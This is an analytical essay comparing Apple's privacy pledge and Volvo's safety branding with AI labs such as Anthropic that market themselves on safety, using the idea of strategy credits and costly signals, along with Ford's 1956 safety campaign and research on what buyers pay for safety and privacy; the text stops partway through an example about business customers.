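# Apple's privacy stance and Volvo's safety brand as analogies for AI labs that sell themselves on safety

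## The two companies, the AI labs and the comparison between them

Some companies sell protection from harm as a feature. Apple does this with privacy, and the Swedish carmaker Volvo has done it with crash safety for decades. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude AI models, has built a similar reputation for AI safety, which ranges from preventing a model from giving customers wrong answers to preventing it from helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic's president has likened its practices to a carmaker's, and a well-known technology analyst has likened the company to Apple. Whether these comparisons hold matters to people who worry about AI, because the labs compete hard with one another and caution could either help or hurt a lab in that competition.

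### The firms

Apple sells phones, computers, tablets and watches, along with services such as app sales and online storage. The iPhone alone brings in about half of its revenue. Privacy became a regular part of Apple's sales pitch in September 2014, when its chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter on the subject. Cook argued that Apple made its money from devices, so it had no need to build profiles of its users for advertisers, an implicit contrast with Google. The letter was partly an attempt to restore trust, because a few weeks earlier thieves had published private photographs of celebrities taken from Apple's online storage. By 2019 Apple was advertising privacy on billboards and television with the slogan "Privacy. That's iPhone."

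Volvo Cars makes passenger cars, mostly sport utility vehicles and estates, and sells roughly 700,000 a year, compared with about ten million for Toyota. The Chinese group Geely has owned it since 2010. Volvo traces its concern with safety to its two founders, who launched their first car in 1927, and its best-known safety contribution is the three-point seat belt, introduced in 1959. But in the United States in the 1960s, Volvo's advertising promoted toughness at least as much as safety, which became the dominant theme only later.

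Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It sells subscriptions to its AI model, Claude, and charges programmers by usage when they build Claude into their own software. Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the seven founders, told a Stanford audience that most of the revenue comes from businesses (McDowell, 2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives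 that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

OpenAI also sells models to businesses and programmers, but it has a much larger consumer following. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), and OpenAI was courting them with video and shopping features. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models, which Google sells to companies through its cloud business and puts into its search engine and phones. Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so the two are not simply rivals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its money from advertising. It uses its models mainly inside its own apps but also offers them to outside developers.

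How a lab makes money affects the comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. By his reasoning, selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that Anthropic keeps advertisements out of Claude partly because people confide in AI tools more than they do on social media. Cook made nearly the same argument about phones in 2014. The argument may well be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because a company that relies on business contracts probably gives up less by refusing advertisements than one with hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing. The analyst Ben Thompson calls such an easy decision a "strategy credit".

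### Differentiation, private benefit and costly signals

Suppose a restaurant owner replaces the wall between the dining room and the kitchen with glass, and some diners choose the restaurant over a cheaper one next door because they can watch the cooks. Economists call this differentiation, which means giving buyers a reason other than price to prefer one firm's product to its rivals'. The owner may describe the glass as a courtesy to the diners, and perhaps it is one, but it also brings in trade. That trade is the owner's private benefit, a term used here for whatever a firm gains from a decision it presents as a sacrifice for others.

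The glass may also be a costly signal, which is an action that reveals a firm's priorities because a firm without them would not find it worthwhile. An owner unwilling to keep the kitchen clean would lose customers by putting in the glass, so diners who see it can reasonably infer that this owner is willing.

What they cannot infer is why. If open kitchens draw big enough crowds, an owner who cares nothing about hygiene for its own sake will install the glass and mop the floor every night. The point is easy to state exactly. Let *c* be the cost of a safety measure, *b* the extra profit the firm expects from it, and *v* the most the firm's leaders would pay for the added safety if it brought in no profit at all. The firm adopts the measure when

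*b* + *v* > *c*.

If a measure costs $10 million and the firm expects it to bring in $15 million of extra profit before subtracting that cost, a firm with *v* = 0 would adopt it too, so an outsider learns nothing about *v* from the adoption. If the firm expects only $4 million, adopting the measure makes sense only if its leaders value the safety itself at more than $6 million. An outsider can therefore learn about the leaders' motives from the shortfall, *c* − *b*, but not from the cost alone.

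Outsiders, however, rarely know *b*, which includes benefits that don't appear on an invoice, such as a better reputation, easier hiring and a friendlier hearing from legislators. A measure that looks like a pure sacrifice may therefore have a large *b*. The relevant figure is the benefit the firm's leaders expected when they made the decision, not the benefit that resulted. So a firm can be sincere and still be unable to prove it with a measure that turned out to benefit it.

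### Two things that go by the name of AI safety

Daniela Amodei conceded at Stanford that "AI safety" has become an overloaded term. Her list included chemical and biological weapons, cyberwarfare, election integrity, child safety and the wellbeing of users. For a comparison with Apple and Volvo, the important distinction is between harms to the customer and very large harms that fall mostly on other people.

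Product safety here means the reliability, security and good behaviour that directly benefit the paying customer. A bank that uses Claude to answer questions about its accounts does not want the model to invent an interest rate or leak one client's details to another. Either mistake hurts the bank, which may then switch to another provider. Anthropic's executives mostly mean this kind of safety when they talk about sales. Kate Jensen, who heads its operations in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and that the test is whether the model does what the customer asked.

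Catastrophic safety means preventing very large harms, from misuse or from loss of control over the AI, that would fall mostly on people other than the customer. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told Kahn, as an example, that the company removes material such as scientific papers on potentially dangerous viruses from Claude's initial training data. This protects the general public, but the bank gains almost nothing from it. The bank asks about mortgages, and if a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen, the bank would be at no greater risk for having bought that model than for having bought another.

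Discussions of AI safety often mix safety for the buyer with safety for everyone else. Kahn, explaining why safety appeals to corporate buyers, gives three examples of what they want a model to refuse to produce: instructions for a bioweapon, company secrets and hate speech. A corporate buyer has an obvious commercial interest in protecting its secrets and avoiding embarrassment. Refusing to give bioweapon instructions mainly protects other people, though the buyer would no doubt prefer not to be associated with a bioweapon.

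Anthropic's safety tools often protect both its customers and the public. The company uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and it employs testers who try to break its safeguards. Either can catch a leaked secret or a request for help with a pathogen. Money spent to protect customers may therefore also give everyone else some protection. How much is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect as much as the public would want.

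Some harms are neither catastrophes nor harms to a lab's own customers. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, for example, and the victims of fraud are not Anthropic's customers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, complains that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from present-day AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her complaint is a good reason not to assume that a lab that markets itself on safety is also preventing everyday harms. However, business customers have the most reason to complain about chatbot errors, so the market is most likely to correct those.

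The division also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting remarks by the Amodeis. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that, until recently, safety and revenue had been "100% in alignment", because businesses dislike risk and do not ask for a model that makes more things up. Dario Amodei said on a podcast, quoted in Fortune (2025), that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves" with its safety work. They can both be right if she was thinking mainly of reliability and he of precautions that customers do not pay for. Her own example of a conflict also involved such a precaution. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, from general release to allow time to repair weaknesses that attackers might use it to exploit. She said that customers wanted the model and that telling them to wait was uncomfortable.

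### Who has compared them, and why it matters

The carmaker comparison comes from Daniela Amodei, who told WIRED in December 2025 that publishing a model's flaws is like a carmaker releasing its crash-test studies, and that the market would reward safe AI. The reasoning is that a frank account of what goes wrong in testing can reassure buyers by showing that the maker looked for problems and fixed them. The analogy works rather well for product safety, because a crash test measures what happens to the people inside the car, who are usually the buyer and the buyer's family. It is much less informative about catastrophic safety, for which a feature that protects pedestrians would be a better automotive parallel.

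Thompson compared Anthropic with Apple in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 article in Stratechery, his newsletter on the business of technology. He called Apple "probably" the closest analogy to Anthropic because both companies present self-serving decisions as service to others, and those decisions often do serve others. He thinks Anthropic believes what it says, though he has some sympathy for the cynics who dismiss its warnings as marketing.

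Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, questions whether safety is a good thing to advertise and proposes airlines as a better guide. According to the historian Richard Popp, airlines were already keeping mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements by the 1930s, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Gioino cites an aviation security expert who says this finally persuaded the industry to drop the word "safe". Gioino grants that Anthropic's warnings have appealed to engineers, corporate buyers and investors, but worries that everyone else may conclude from them that all AI is dangerous, including Claude.

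The historical part of this argument is persuasive, but its application to Anthropic is less so. The polls Gioino cites show that Americans distrust AI, but not that Anthropic's warnings are the cause. Dario Amodei denies that they are, and blames the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it has promised. Still, the airlines are a useful reminder that Apple and Volvo both succeeded. A comparison that uses only those two assumes from the start that a safety brand (a public reputation for being safer than rivals, which a firm uses to win customers, staff, investors or influence) can benefit the firm.

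If selling on safety does pay, that is good news for Anthropic, whose strategy depends on it. Anthropic says it is building a technology it considers dangerous as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The phrase comes from the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, quoted in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. A lab that cannot earn enough to stay at the frontier loses the bet. Daniela Amodei described the hoped-for mechanism in a January 2026 interview with the investment firm Sixth Street, *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*. She said that businesses chose Claude partly for its safeguards, and that competitors then found they had to offer safeguards too. On this view, no one needs to trust the labs' motives, because customer demand pushes them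 to offer safeguards.

The better this works, the less we can learn from Anthropic's conduct about what it would do if safety stopped being profitable. When *b* exceeds *c*, a lab that cares about preventing catastrophe and a lab that cares only about sales behave alike. Anthropic's statements will not settle the question, because it has reason to say different things to different audiences. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to bear real costs for safety so that it looks like a normal company to investors. A firm recruiting safety researchers would have an incentive to emphasize both.

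For product safety, a lab's motives seem largely irrelevant so long as its models are safe. A bank has little reason to care why its chatbot is reliable, provided that it stays reliable. But where a precaution mainly protects strangers, customers may never pay enough to cover its cost. In that case, unless a law requires the precaution, the lab's only remaining reason to bear the cost is *v*.

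## Promises that are cheap for one firm and expensive for its rivals

The same promise can cost one company very little and another most of its income. When Apple promised to keep little information about its customers, it gave up something it hardly used. Google and Meta could not have made that promise without damaging their advertising businesses, which paid for almost everything else they did.

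### How Apple, Google and Meta earn their money

Apple (2026) reported revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The iPhone brought in $254 billion, or 53% (Evans, 2026, *Apple Q4 financials*). Services, such as app sales, online storage and subscriptions, brought in $123 billion, or 26% (GadgetBond, 2026, *Apple Services reaches new all-time revenue high*). Macs, iPads, watches and other devices brought in the remaining 21%. In 2025, advertising supplied nearly three quarters of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about 98% at Meta.

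Advertising income depends on personal data because advertisers pay more to reach likely buyers. Suppose two people open Instagram, which Meta owns, and one of them has spent the week reading about marathons. Meta can tell them apart because it keeps records of what people look at, so a maker of running shoes will bid much more to appear on the runner's screen. Meta also wants to know whether the runner bought the shoes, since advertisers spend more when they can see results. Tim Cook has accused Google and Facebook of "selling data", an accusation Ben Thompson calls wrong in Stratechery's *Strategy Taxes and Credits*. Strictly, the two companies keep the data and sell access to the people it describes. Either way, a company that threw its records away would have to sell the same advertising space for less. Google would suffer somewhat less than Meta, because a person who types "running shoes"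 into a search engine has already revealed what to advertise.

Apple collects the price of an iPhone up front, so it keeps that money even if it deletes the owner's map searches.

### The strategy credit

In June 2013 newspapers reported that nine American internet companies were giving the National Security Agency access to customer data through a programme called Prism. Apple (2013) denied giving any agency direct access to its servers. It disclosed that American law enforcement had made between 4,000 and 5,000 requests for customer data in the previous six months. It said that it did not "maintain a mountain of personal details" about customers, and that it could not hand over some kinds of information "because we choose not to retain it". For example, it said it did not store location, map searches or requests to Siri, its voice assistant, in identifiable form. It also said that it could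 not decrypt messages sent through iMessage.

Thompson thought this deserved neither praise nor blame. In Stratechery's *Strategy Credit*, which he wrote in response, he defined a strategy credit as "an uncomplicated decision that makes a company look good" compared with companies that face much harder trade-offs. He contrasted it with a "strategy tax", which hurts a product but serves the company's wider goals. For example, Microsoft released Office for the iPhone but not the iPad, which was bad for Office but probably good for Windows tablets. Apple's decision about map searches was a credit because its business had no use for them, though Thompson noted that it willingly kept customers' credit card details.

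Apple more or less conceded the point later that year. In a report on government requests, which Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *A Technological Optimist, but Just*, Apple wrote that its "main business is not about collecting information". Thompson borrowed a distinction from Bishop Whately, by way of the economist John Kay, between an honest man and a man for whom honesty is the best policy. Honesty may one day stop being the best policy for the second man, and nobody else will know when. To judge Apple's goodness, Thompson suggested looking at its supply chain, where good conduct would cost a hardware company money. He cited a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation into Malaysian factories working on Apple contracts, where recruiters had charged migrant workers fees that could amount to a year's wages or more.

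Thompson's definition translates easily into the previous section's terms of expected profit (*b*), cost (*c*) and the leaders' own concern (*v*). A promise is a strategy credit when

*b* > *c* for the firm that makes it, and *b* < *c* for its rival.

As before, the promise points to some motive besides profit only when *c* exceeds *b* for the firm that makes it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a privacy promise would bring any firm $5 a user in extra sales. Keeping it costs Apple $2 a user, for engineering and the occasional worse feature. It costs an advertising firm $40 a user, because its advertisements lose most of their value. Apple gains $3 a user, so it makes the promise even if its leaders care nothing about privacy. The advertising firm would lose $35 a user, so it makes the promise only if its leaders value their users' privacy at more than that.

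The two firms' conduct therefore doesn't show which one cares more about privacy. Suppose the advertising firm's leaders would give up $30 a user to protect privacy and Apple's would give up nothing. Apple would still make the promise, and the advertising firm would still refuse. The public would probably conclude, wrongly, that Apple cares more.

Apple's customers get the protection regardless, and Apple gets an advantage that is hard to copy. The advertising firm cannot match Apple's promise because doing so would cost it $35 a user, whereas a rival can match a better camera within a year or so. Peters (2019), in *Ben Thompson*, quotes a newsletter in which Thompson also recognized this advantage, observing that Apple's privacy credit had "become more valuable over time".

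### Whether privacy cost Apple anything

Thompson said in 2013 that the decision "wasn't difficult at all". Roblog's *Sustainability and strategy credits* (2021) makes much the same argument, on the grounds that selling hardware requires little or no personal data. This seems right about map searches in 2013 but is less convincing for Apple's business as a whole, because data has uses besides advertising.

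One of those uses is to improve products. Gerwitz (2015), in *How Will “Privacy” Limit Apple?*, suggested that Apple's reluctance to collect usage data could make it slower to discover flaws. Whenever he gave up on Apple's maps and switched to Google's, he hoped Apple was paying attention. Pixel Envy's *On Privacy and Service Offering Quality* gives the example of Google Photos, which could find every picture of a cat in a user's collection without anyone labelling them. Google could learn from billions of people's image searches, and the post expresses doubt that Apple could match the quality of Google's cloud services while keeping data private.

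The doubt proved too pessimistic. In 2016 Apple introduced a similar search that ran on the phone, so the photographs did not have to go to Apple for analysis. This took extra engineering, but Apple did not have to go without the feature. Processing on the phone also suits a company that sells phones, because it gives customers a reason to buy one with a faster chip.

Siri is a harder case. Apple announced a more capable, more personal version in 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. By November 2026 Apple was promoting an "all-new Siri AI". Evans lists the cost of introducing it among the reasons Apple expected lower profit margins.

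Apple's late start on large language models seems a likelier reason for Siri's weakness than its privacy promise. The promise may have held Siri back a little, because companies learn from seeing where their assistants fail, and Apple had restricted its own access to that information. But OpenAI and Anthropic started with no phones, maps or users and still built much better assistants. They trained their first models largely on public text, which Apple's promise did not prevent it from using. The promise did affect the terms of the rescue. Apple said that the new features would run on its devices and on its own specially secured servers, which is presumably harder than sending everything to Google.

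Apple also gave up some advertising income. It sells advertisements, mainly in its App Store, and Evans reports record advertising revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026. It could have sold many more with detailed profiles of more than a billion fairly prosperous people. Economists would count the lost profit as a cost, even though it never appears in Apple's accounts. Nobody knows how large that loss is, partly because Apple might have sold fewer phones if it had profiled its customers.

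Apple did not give up the large sum that Google pays it to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's web browser. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, put the payment for 2022 at an estimated $20 billion. That was about a quarter of Apple's services revenue at the time. A witness for Google accidentally revealed during the trial that Apple received 36% of what Google earned from searches made in Safari. Apple was therefore telling customers that it had no interest in profiling them while taking a share of the revenue of a company that did.

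In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals but let it keep paying for default placement. He reasoned that a ban on payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them. His final judgment limited such contracts to one year, so Apple now has to renegotiate them more often.

Apple can reply that its promise concerns the data that Apple collects, and that users can choose another search engine. Eddy Cue, the executive in charge of Apple's services, testified that there was no good alternative to Google, and most users would probably agree. Apple might have made Google the default without payment. Still, Apple had about two billion devices in use at the start of 2023, so the payment came to roughly $10 a device. Refusing it would have made commercial sense only if Apple expected a stricter promise to bring in more than $10 a device in extra profit. Apple's promise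 stopped short of the point where it would have become very expensive, which is what one would expect if *v* were small, but also if Apple's leaders sincerely thought Google was the best search engine.

Apple's privacy stance did have drawbacks for the company, and probably larger ones as its products came to rely on AI. The label "strategy credit" still fits, because it requires only that the drawbacks be smaller than the benefit.

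### Advertising in ChatGPT, and none in Claude

AI developers had no obvious equivalent of Apple's privacy promise until January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* explains that the ads appear on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, but not on business plans or the more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI's stated reason was that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available "at free and affordable price points" (Fortune, 2026). The Information reported that OpenAI also hoped to earn $110 billion through 2030 from non-paying users, who made up the vast majority of ChatGPT's nearly 900 million weekly users.

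ChatGPT's advertising system resembles Google's search advertising but can use more information. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company chooses an advertisement to match the current conversation. In some countries, depending on the user's settings, it may also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it labels advertisements and keeps them separate from answers, that they do not influence the answers, and that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

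Anthropic responded in February with *Claude is a space to think*, which pledged that Claude would remain free of advertising. Its main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would look for the cause, whereas one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would do harm, because they would reward the company for getting people to spend more time with Claude. It promoted the pledge with Super Bowl commercials. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* gives their titles as "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", and their tagline as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

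The commercials showed AI advisers interrupting their advice to promote a product, which OpenAI had said its advertisements would not do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials dishonest, and he was right that they misrepresented OpenAI's plans. He added that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions who cannot pay for a subscription. That point has some merit, since an assistant funded by advertising may be better than none for someone who cannot afford $20 a month. But Anthropic offers a free version of Claude, and it acknowledges in its pledge that the choice has "tradeoffs" on which other companies might reasonably differ.

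The pledge looks very much like a strategy credit. OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, rising to $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2030 forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which gives about $36 a user, close to the invented $40 for the advertising firm. The $100 billion would be nearly three times the $35 billion that OpenAI expects from all its products in 2026. A permanent promise to carry no advertising would have cost OpenAI that expected income, less the expense of earning it.

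For Anthropic the sums are far smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude had 100 million weekly users and that each was worth about $2.50 a year, which is what OpenAI expected from each of its roughly one billion users in 2026. Advertising would then bring Anthropic $250 million a year, less than half a percent of its revenue at the current pace. Even at the rate OpenAI forecasts for 2030, the same users would bring in $3.6 billion, or about 5%. By forgoing that revenue, Anthropic clearly distinguishes itself from its largest rival, and it seems to have thought the distinction worth paying for Super Bowl ads to promote.

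The pledge may still be sincere. Anthropic's reasoning about incentives is sound, and its users benefit whatever its motives. But a company with *v* = 0 and the same customers could easily have made the same decision. Anthropic also leaves itself room to change its mind, promising to be "transparent about our reasons" if it ever needs to revisit the policy.

Anthropic was less restrained with data it could use. In August 2025 it began asking consumer-plan users for permission to train future models on their conversations, with the setting on by default, though it exempted business customers. Unlike advertising space, conversations are valuable for training AI models, so a promise of restraint here would have deprived Anthropic of useful training data. Apple's treatment of map searches and its arrangement with Google show a similar contrast.

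The forecasts could be wrong. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue was $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. The higher figure may reflect only a seasonal peak, and either one is less than a tenth of OpenAI's expected revenue for the year. For now, OpenAI gets most of its revenue from people and companies that pay for its models, as Anthropic does.

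### Delaying a model

The advertising pledge protects the customer and has little to do with catastrophe. A lab worried about catastrophic harm might instead delay a powerful model or restrict who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Apple's privacy promise is cheaper for Apple than for its rivals, but such a step would cost OpenAI and Anthropic similar amounts of revenue because they sell much the same thing to many of the same buyers.

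In the invented example, the promise could instead be a delay of several months. It would still bring in $5 a user through a better reputation, but it would now cost each lab $40 a user, because customers take their work to whoever has the best model. Each lab would therefore lose $35 a user by delaying. If neither lab's leaders value safety at more than that, neither delays. If one lab does delay, outsiders can infer that its leaders either value safety at more than $35 a user or expected some benefit that outsiders have overlooked. Outsiders could not have inferred this from the advertising pledge.

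The cost to each lab also depends on what the other does. Suppose that if both delay, each keeps its customers and loses only $10 a user because sales come later. Neither gains the $5 from looking more careful than the other. A lab whose leaders value the added safety at $15 would want a joint delay, which costs less than that. It would not delay alone, because $15 and $5 together are well below the $40 it would lose. So a lab that calls for everyone to slow down while continuing at full speed is not necessarily being hypocritical. But a lab that cares nothing for safety could do the same if it was confident that no one would accept the proposal.

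The assumption that a delay costs every lab the same is only approximate. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so a late Gemini model would put a smaller share of its income at risk than a late Claude would for Anthropic. A delay might therefore come closest to a strategy credit for Google, although Google also risks losing search users to chatbots. A lab without enough computing capacity to serve a new model to everyone who wants it loses fewer sales by limiting access. Outsiders who want to infer motives from a delay therefore need to know how much the lab could have sold in the meantime. This is even harder to judge when any lost sales would come later. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January 2027. Anthropic lost no immediate sales by doing so, but it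 will lose some later if its next model arrives after a competitor's.

Some precautions against catastrophe are strategy credits, though, such as keeping a model's weights private. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can run the model and train away its safeguards. Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model, which is a real precaution and also protects the product it sells. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pointed out that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving away the weights of its Llama models did not undercut its revenue. Meta presented openness as a service to the world, much as Anthropic presents caution. Both policies may have been sincere, and both suited the company that adopted them. Thompson's own one-line example of a strategy credit, in 2013, was Google's decision to make Android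 open source.

### Selling to businesses

Dario Amodei argues that selling to businesses spares Anthropic the temptation consumer companies face to make their products addictive. His argument holds up fairly well. A company that uses Claude to process invoices wants them to be correct and doesn't want its staff to spend extra time on them. In its pledge, Anthropic similarly notes that the most useful conversation for an individual may be a short one.

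But business customers create temptations too. Anthropic charges many of them by the amount of text its models read and write, so in the short run it earns more when Claude uses more text to reach an answer. Competition limits this, because businesses can compare the cost of a finished task, and Anthropic has advertised reductions in that cost. A subtler problem is that the business paying for Claude is often not the person talking to it. Anthropic's pledge rules out product placements by advertisers in conversations with Claude, but a retailer that builds a shopping assistant on Claude can instruct it to recommend the retailer's own goods. The shopper may then face the conflict of interest Anthropic warned about in its example of the poor sleeper, with the retailer in place of the advertiser.

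The most serious objection is that a lab that earns its money from business contracts may lose more by holding back its best model than a lab that earns its money from advertising. Businesses buy AI models largely for what the models can do, and a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. A person who asks ChatGPT for recipes is unlikely to notice that a better model exists, let alone leave because of it. If so, Anthropic's reliance on business contracts, which made it cheap to refuse advertisements, would also make it expensive to delay a release.

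Amodei could reply that businesses also punish unreliable models, but that pressure gives a lab little reason to hold back a model that works well for its customers.

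## Whether buyers, staff and investors pay for safety

American carmakers used to say that safety doesn't sell. If they were right, and if AI buyers resemble car buyers, a lab that spends heavily on safeguards will earn little of that money back. The saying comes largely from Ford's safety campaign of 1955 and 1956, but the evidence from that campaign is mixed.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 models with safety features it called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that would collapse slowly under the driver's weight, and a mirror less likely to scatter broken glass. Seat belts and dashboard padding cost extra. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, championed the programme. *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation (Ronan, 1979), reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to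 almost $22 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. On live television, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. Many motorists thought a belt would trap them in a crash and that it was better to be thrown clear, so they would not pay for one, however much they valued their lives. Researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, but few car buyers read crash research.

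Even so, one Ford buyer in seven ordered belts, far more than the company had expected. Most buyers declined them, although they were cheap relative to the car. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, a museum note on a sales catalogue, gives the price as $9, on a car that cost around $2,000. Ronan puts a pair for the front seat at about $30 installed.

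Chevrolet, the best-selling brand of General Motors (GM), pulled ahead that winter. In late January Ford's management told its publicists to go back to styling and performance, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Ford executives blamed falling sales for the change. Many in the industry concluded that selling safety did not increase car sales, a view The Henry Ford shares in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), Ford scrapped the Lifeguard package the next year. In Ronan's more detailed account, Ford kept the features but stopped promoting them, which suggests that management had lost faith in the advertising more than in the equipment.

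Ronan concludes that safety did sell. 1956 was a poor year for the whole industry, but Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4% while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford might have expected to lose ground, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own. Some Ford officials thought the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars. In a survey at the Chicago motor show, 31% of the people who wanted to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason.

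These figures don't quite support the conclusion. By Ronan's own account, Ford's share was about 27% in early 1956, after months of safety advertising, and higher at the end of the year, after Ford had gone back to advertising horsepower. The Chicago survey doesn't show how many of the 31% would have wanted a Ford anyway. The campaign did no obvious harm, and a minority of buyers cared enough about safety to pay for it, but one bad year isn't enough to tell how many extra cars the campaign sold.

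### Volvo's advertising and what buyers pay

A small carmaker can prosper by appealing strongly to a minority of buyers. One buyer in seven is a disappointing market for Ford, but it would have been an enormous one for Volvo, which has never sold much more than 1% of new cars in the United States.

Volvo's safety advertising grew out of earlier advertising about toughness. Its American slogan in the early 1960s was "Drive it like you hate it", and the advertisements promised a car that would survive bad roads and careless owners. A well-known later advertisement showed a stack of Volvos, with the bottom car holding up all the others. This was still a claim about strength, but a reader could easily imagine the same roof holding up in a rollover. By around 1990, Volvo's advertisements featured stories of drivers who credited their cars with saving their lives. A 1990 commercial in which a monster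 truck failed to crush a Volvo turned out to be faked.

Volvo had two advantages over Ford. Americans had already heard a great deal about what a well-designed car could do in a crash, because Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had appeared in 1965 and Congress had passed a car safety law the next year. Volvo also kept promoting safety for decades, whereas Ford gave up within months. Even then, the audience was limited. In the early 1980s, when nearly every car had seat belts and wearing one cost nothing, only 15% of Americans said they wore one, according to the University of Illinois Archives.

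Economists estimate what buyers pay for safety by comparing the prices of cars with different fatality records, after allowing for differences in size, power and fuel economy. In a 1995 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi used data on almost 3,000 American households to estimate that buyers implicitly valued a life at $2.6 million to $3.7 million. At $3 million, a buyer would pay $300 a year for a car that reduced the annual risk of a death by one in 10,000. Car buyers as a group therefore seem to pay for safety, even though many of them would never have ordered a seat belt as an extra.

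This estimate is for the value of safety, and a safety brand may be worth more or less than the safety behind it. It is hard to isolate what the Volvo name adds because someone who pays more for a Volvo is also paying for its size, seats and perhaps status. Ideally, one would compare the prices of identical cars sold under different badges.

### Two dollars for privacy

People say they care about privacy. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans were concerned about how companies used their data, but most of them presumably kept using Google and Facebook.

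*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested how much people would give up for privacy by giving free gift cards to shoppers at a mall. Some shoppers received a $10 card that left their purchases anonymous, and could swap it for a $12 card that linked the purchases to their names. About 52% kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card, and only about 10% of them swapped it for the anonymous $10 one.

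Both groups had to choose between privacy and $2, but their choices differed greatly depending on which card they already held. People will often refuse to sell privacy they already have but seldom buy it if they don't, so there may be no single figure for what it is worth to them.

This result suits Apple, because an iPhone arrives with much of its privacy protection switched on and customers never see a separate price for it, just as Ford's customers never saw a price for the stronger door latches. For the same reason, we cannot tell from Apple's sales how many customers would pay for the protection if Apple charged for it. Continued use of Facebook is equally hard to interpret, since a person may strongly dislike the tracking but stay because their friends are there.

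AI labs also sell safety as part of the product. Customers don't pay separately for a version of Claude that is harder to trick, so the value they place on safety has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

### What business customers say and what they choose

A business deciding what to pay for a safer model can reason like the car buyer. If it considers only its own interests, the most extra it should pay is

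*r* × *L*,

where *r* is the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* is what the accident would cost the business. For the car, *r* was one in 10,000 a year and *L* was $3 million. Now take a bank that would lose $50 million if its AI model leaked clients' records, and suppose that a safer model reduces the chance of this from 2% a year to 1%. The bank should pay up to $500,000 a year extra. A small games studio that would lose $1 million from a leak should pay only $10,000, and will probably choose its model on other grounds.

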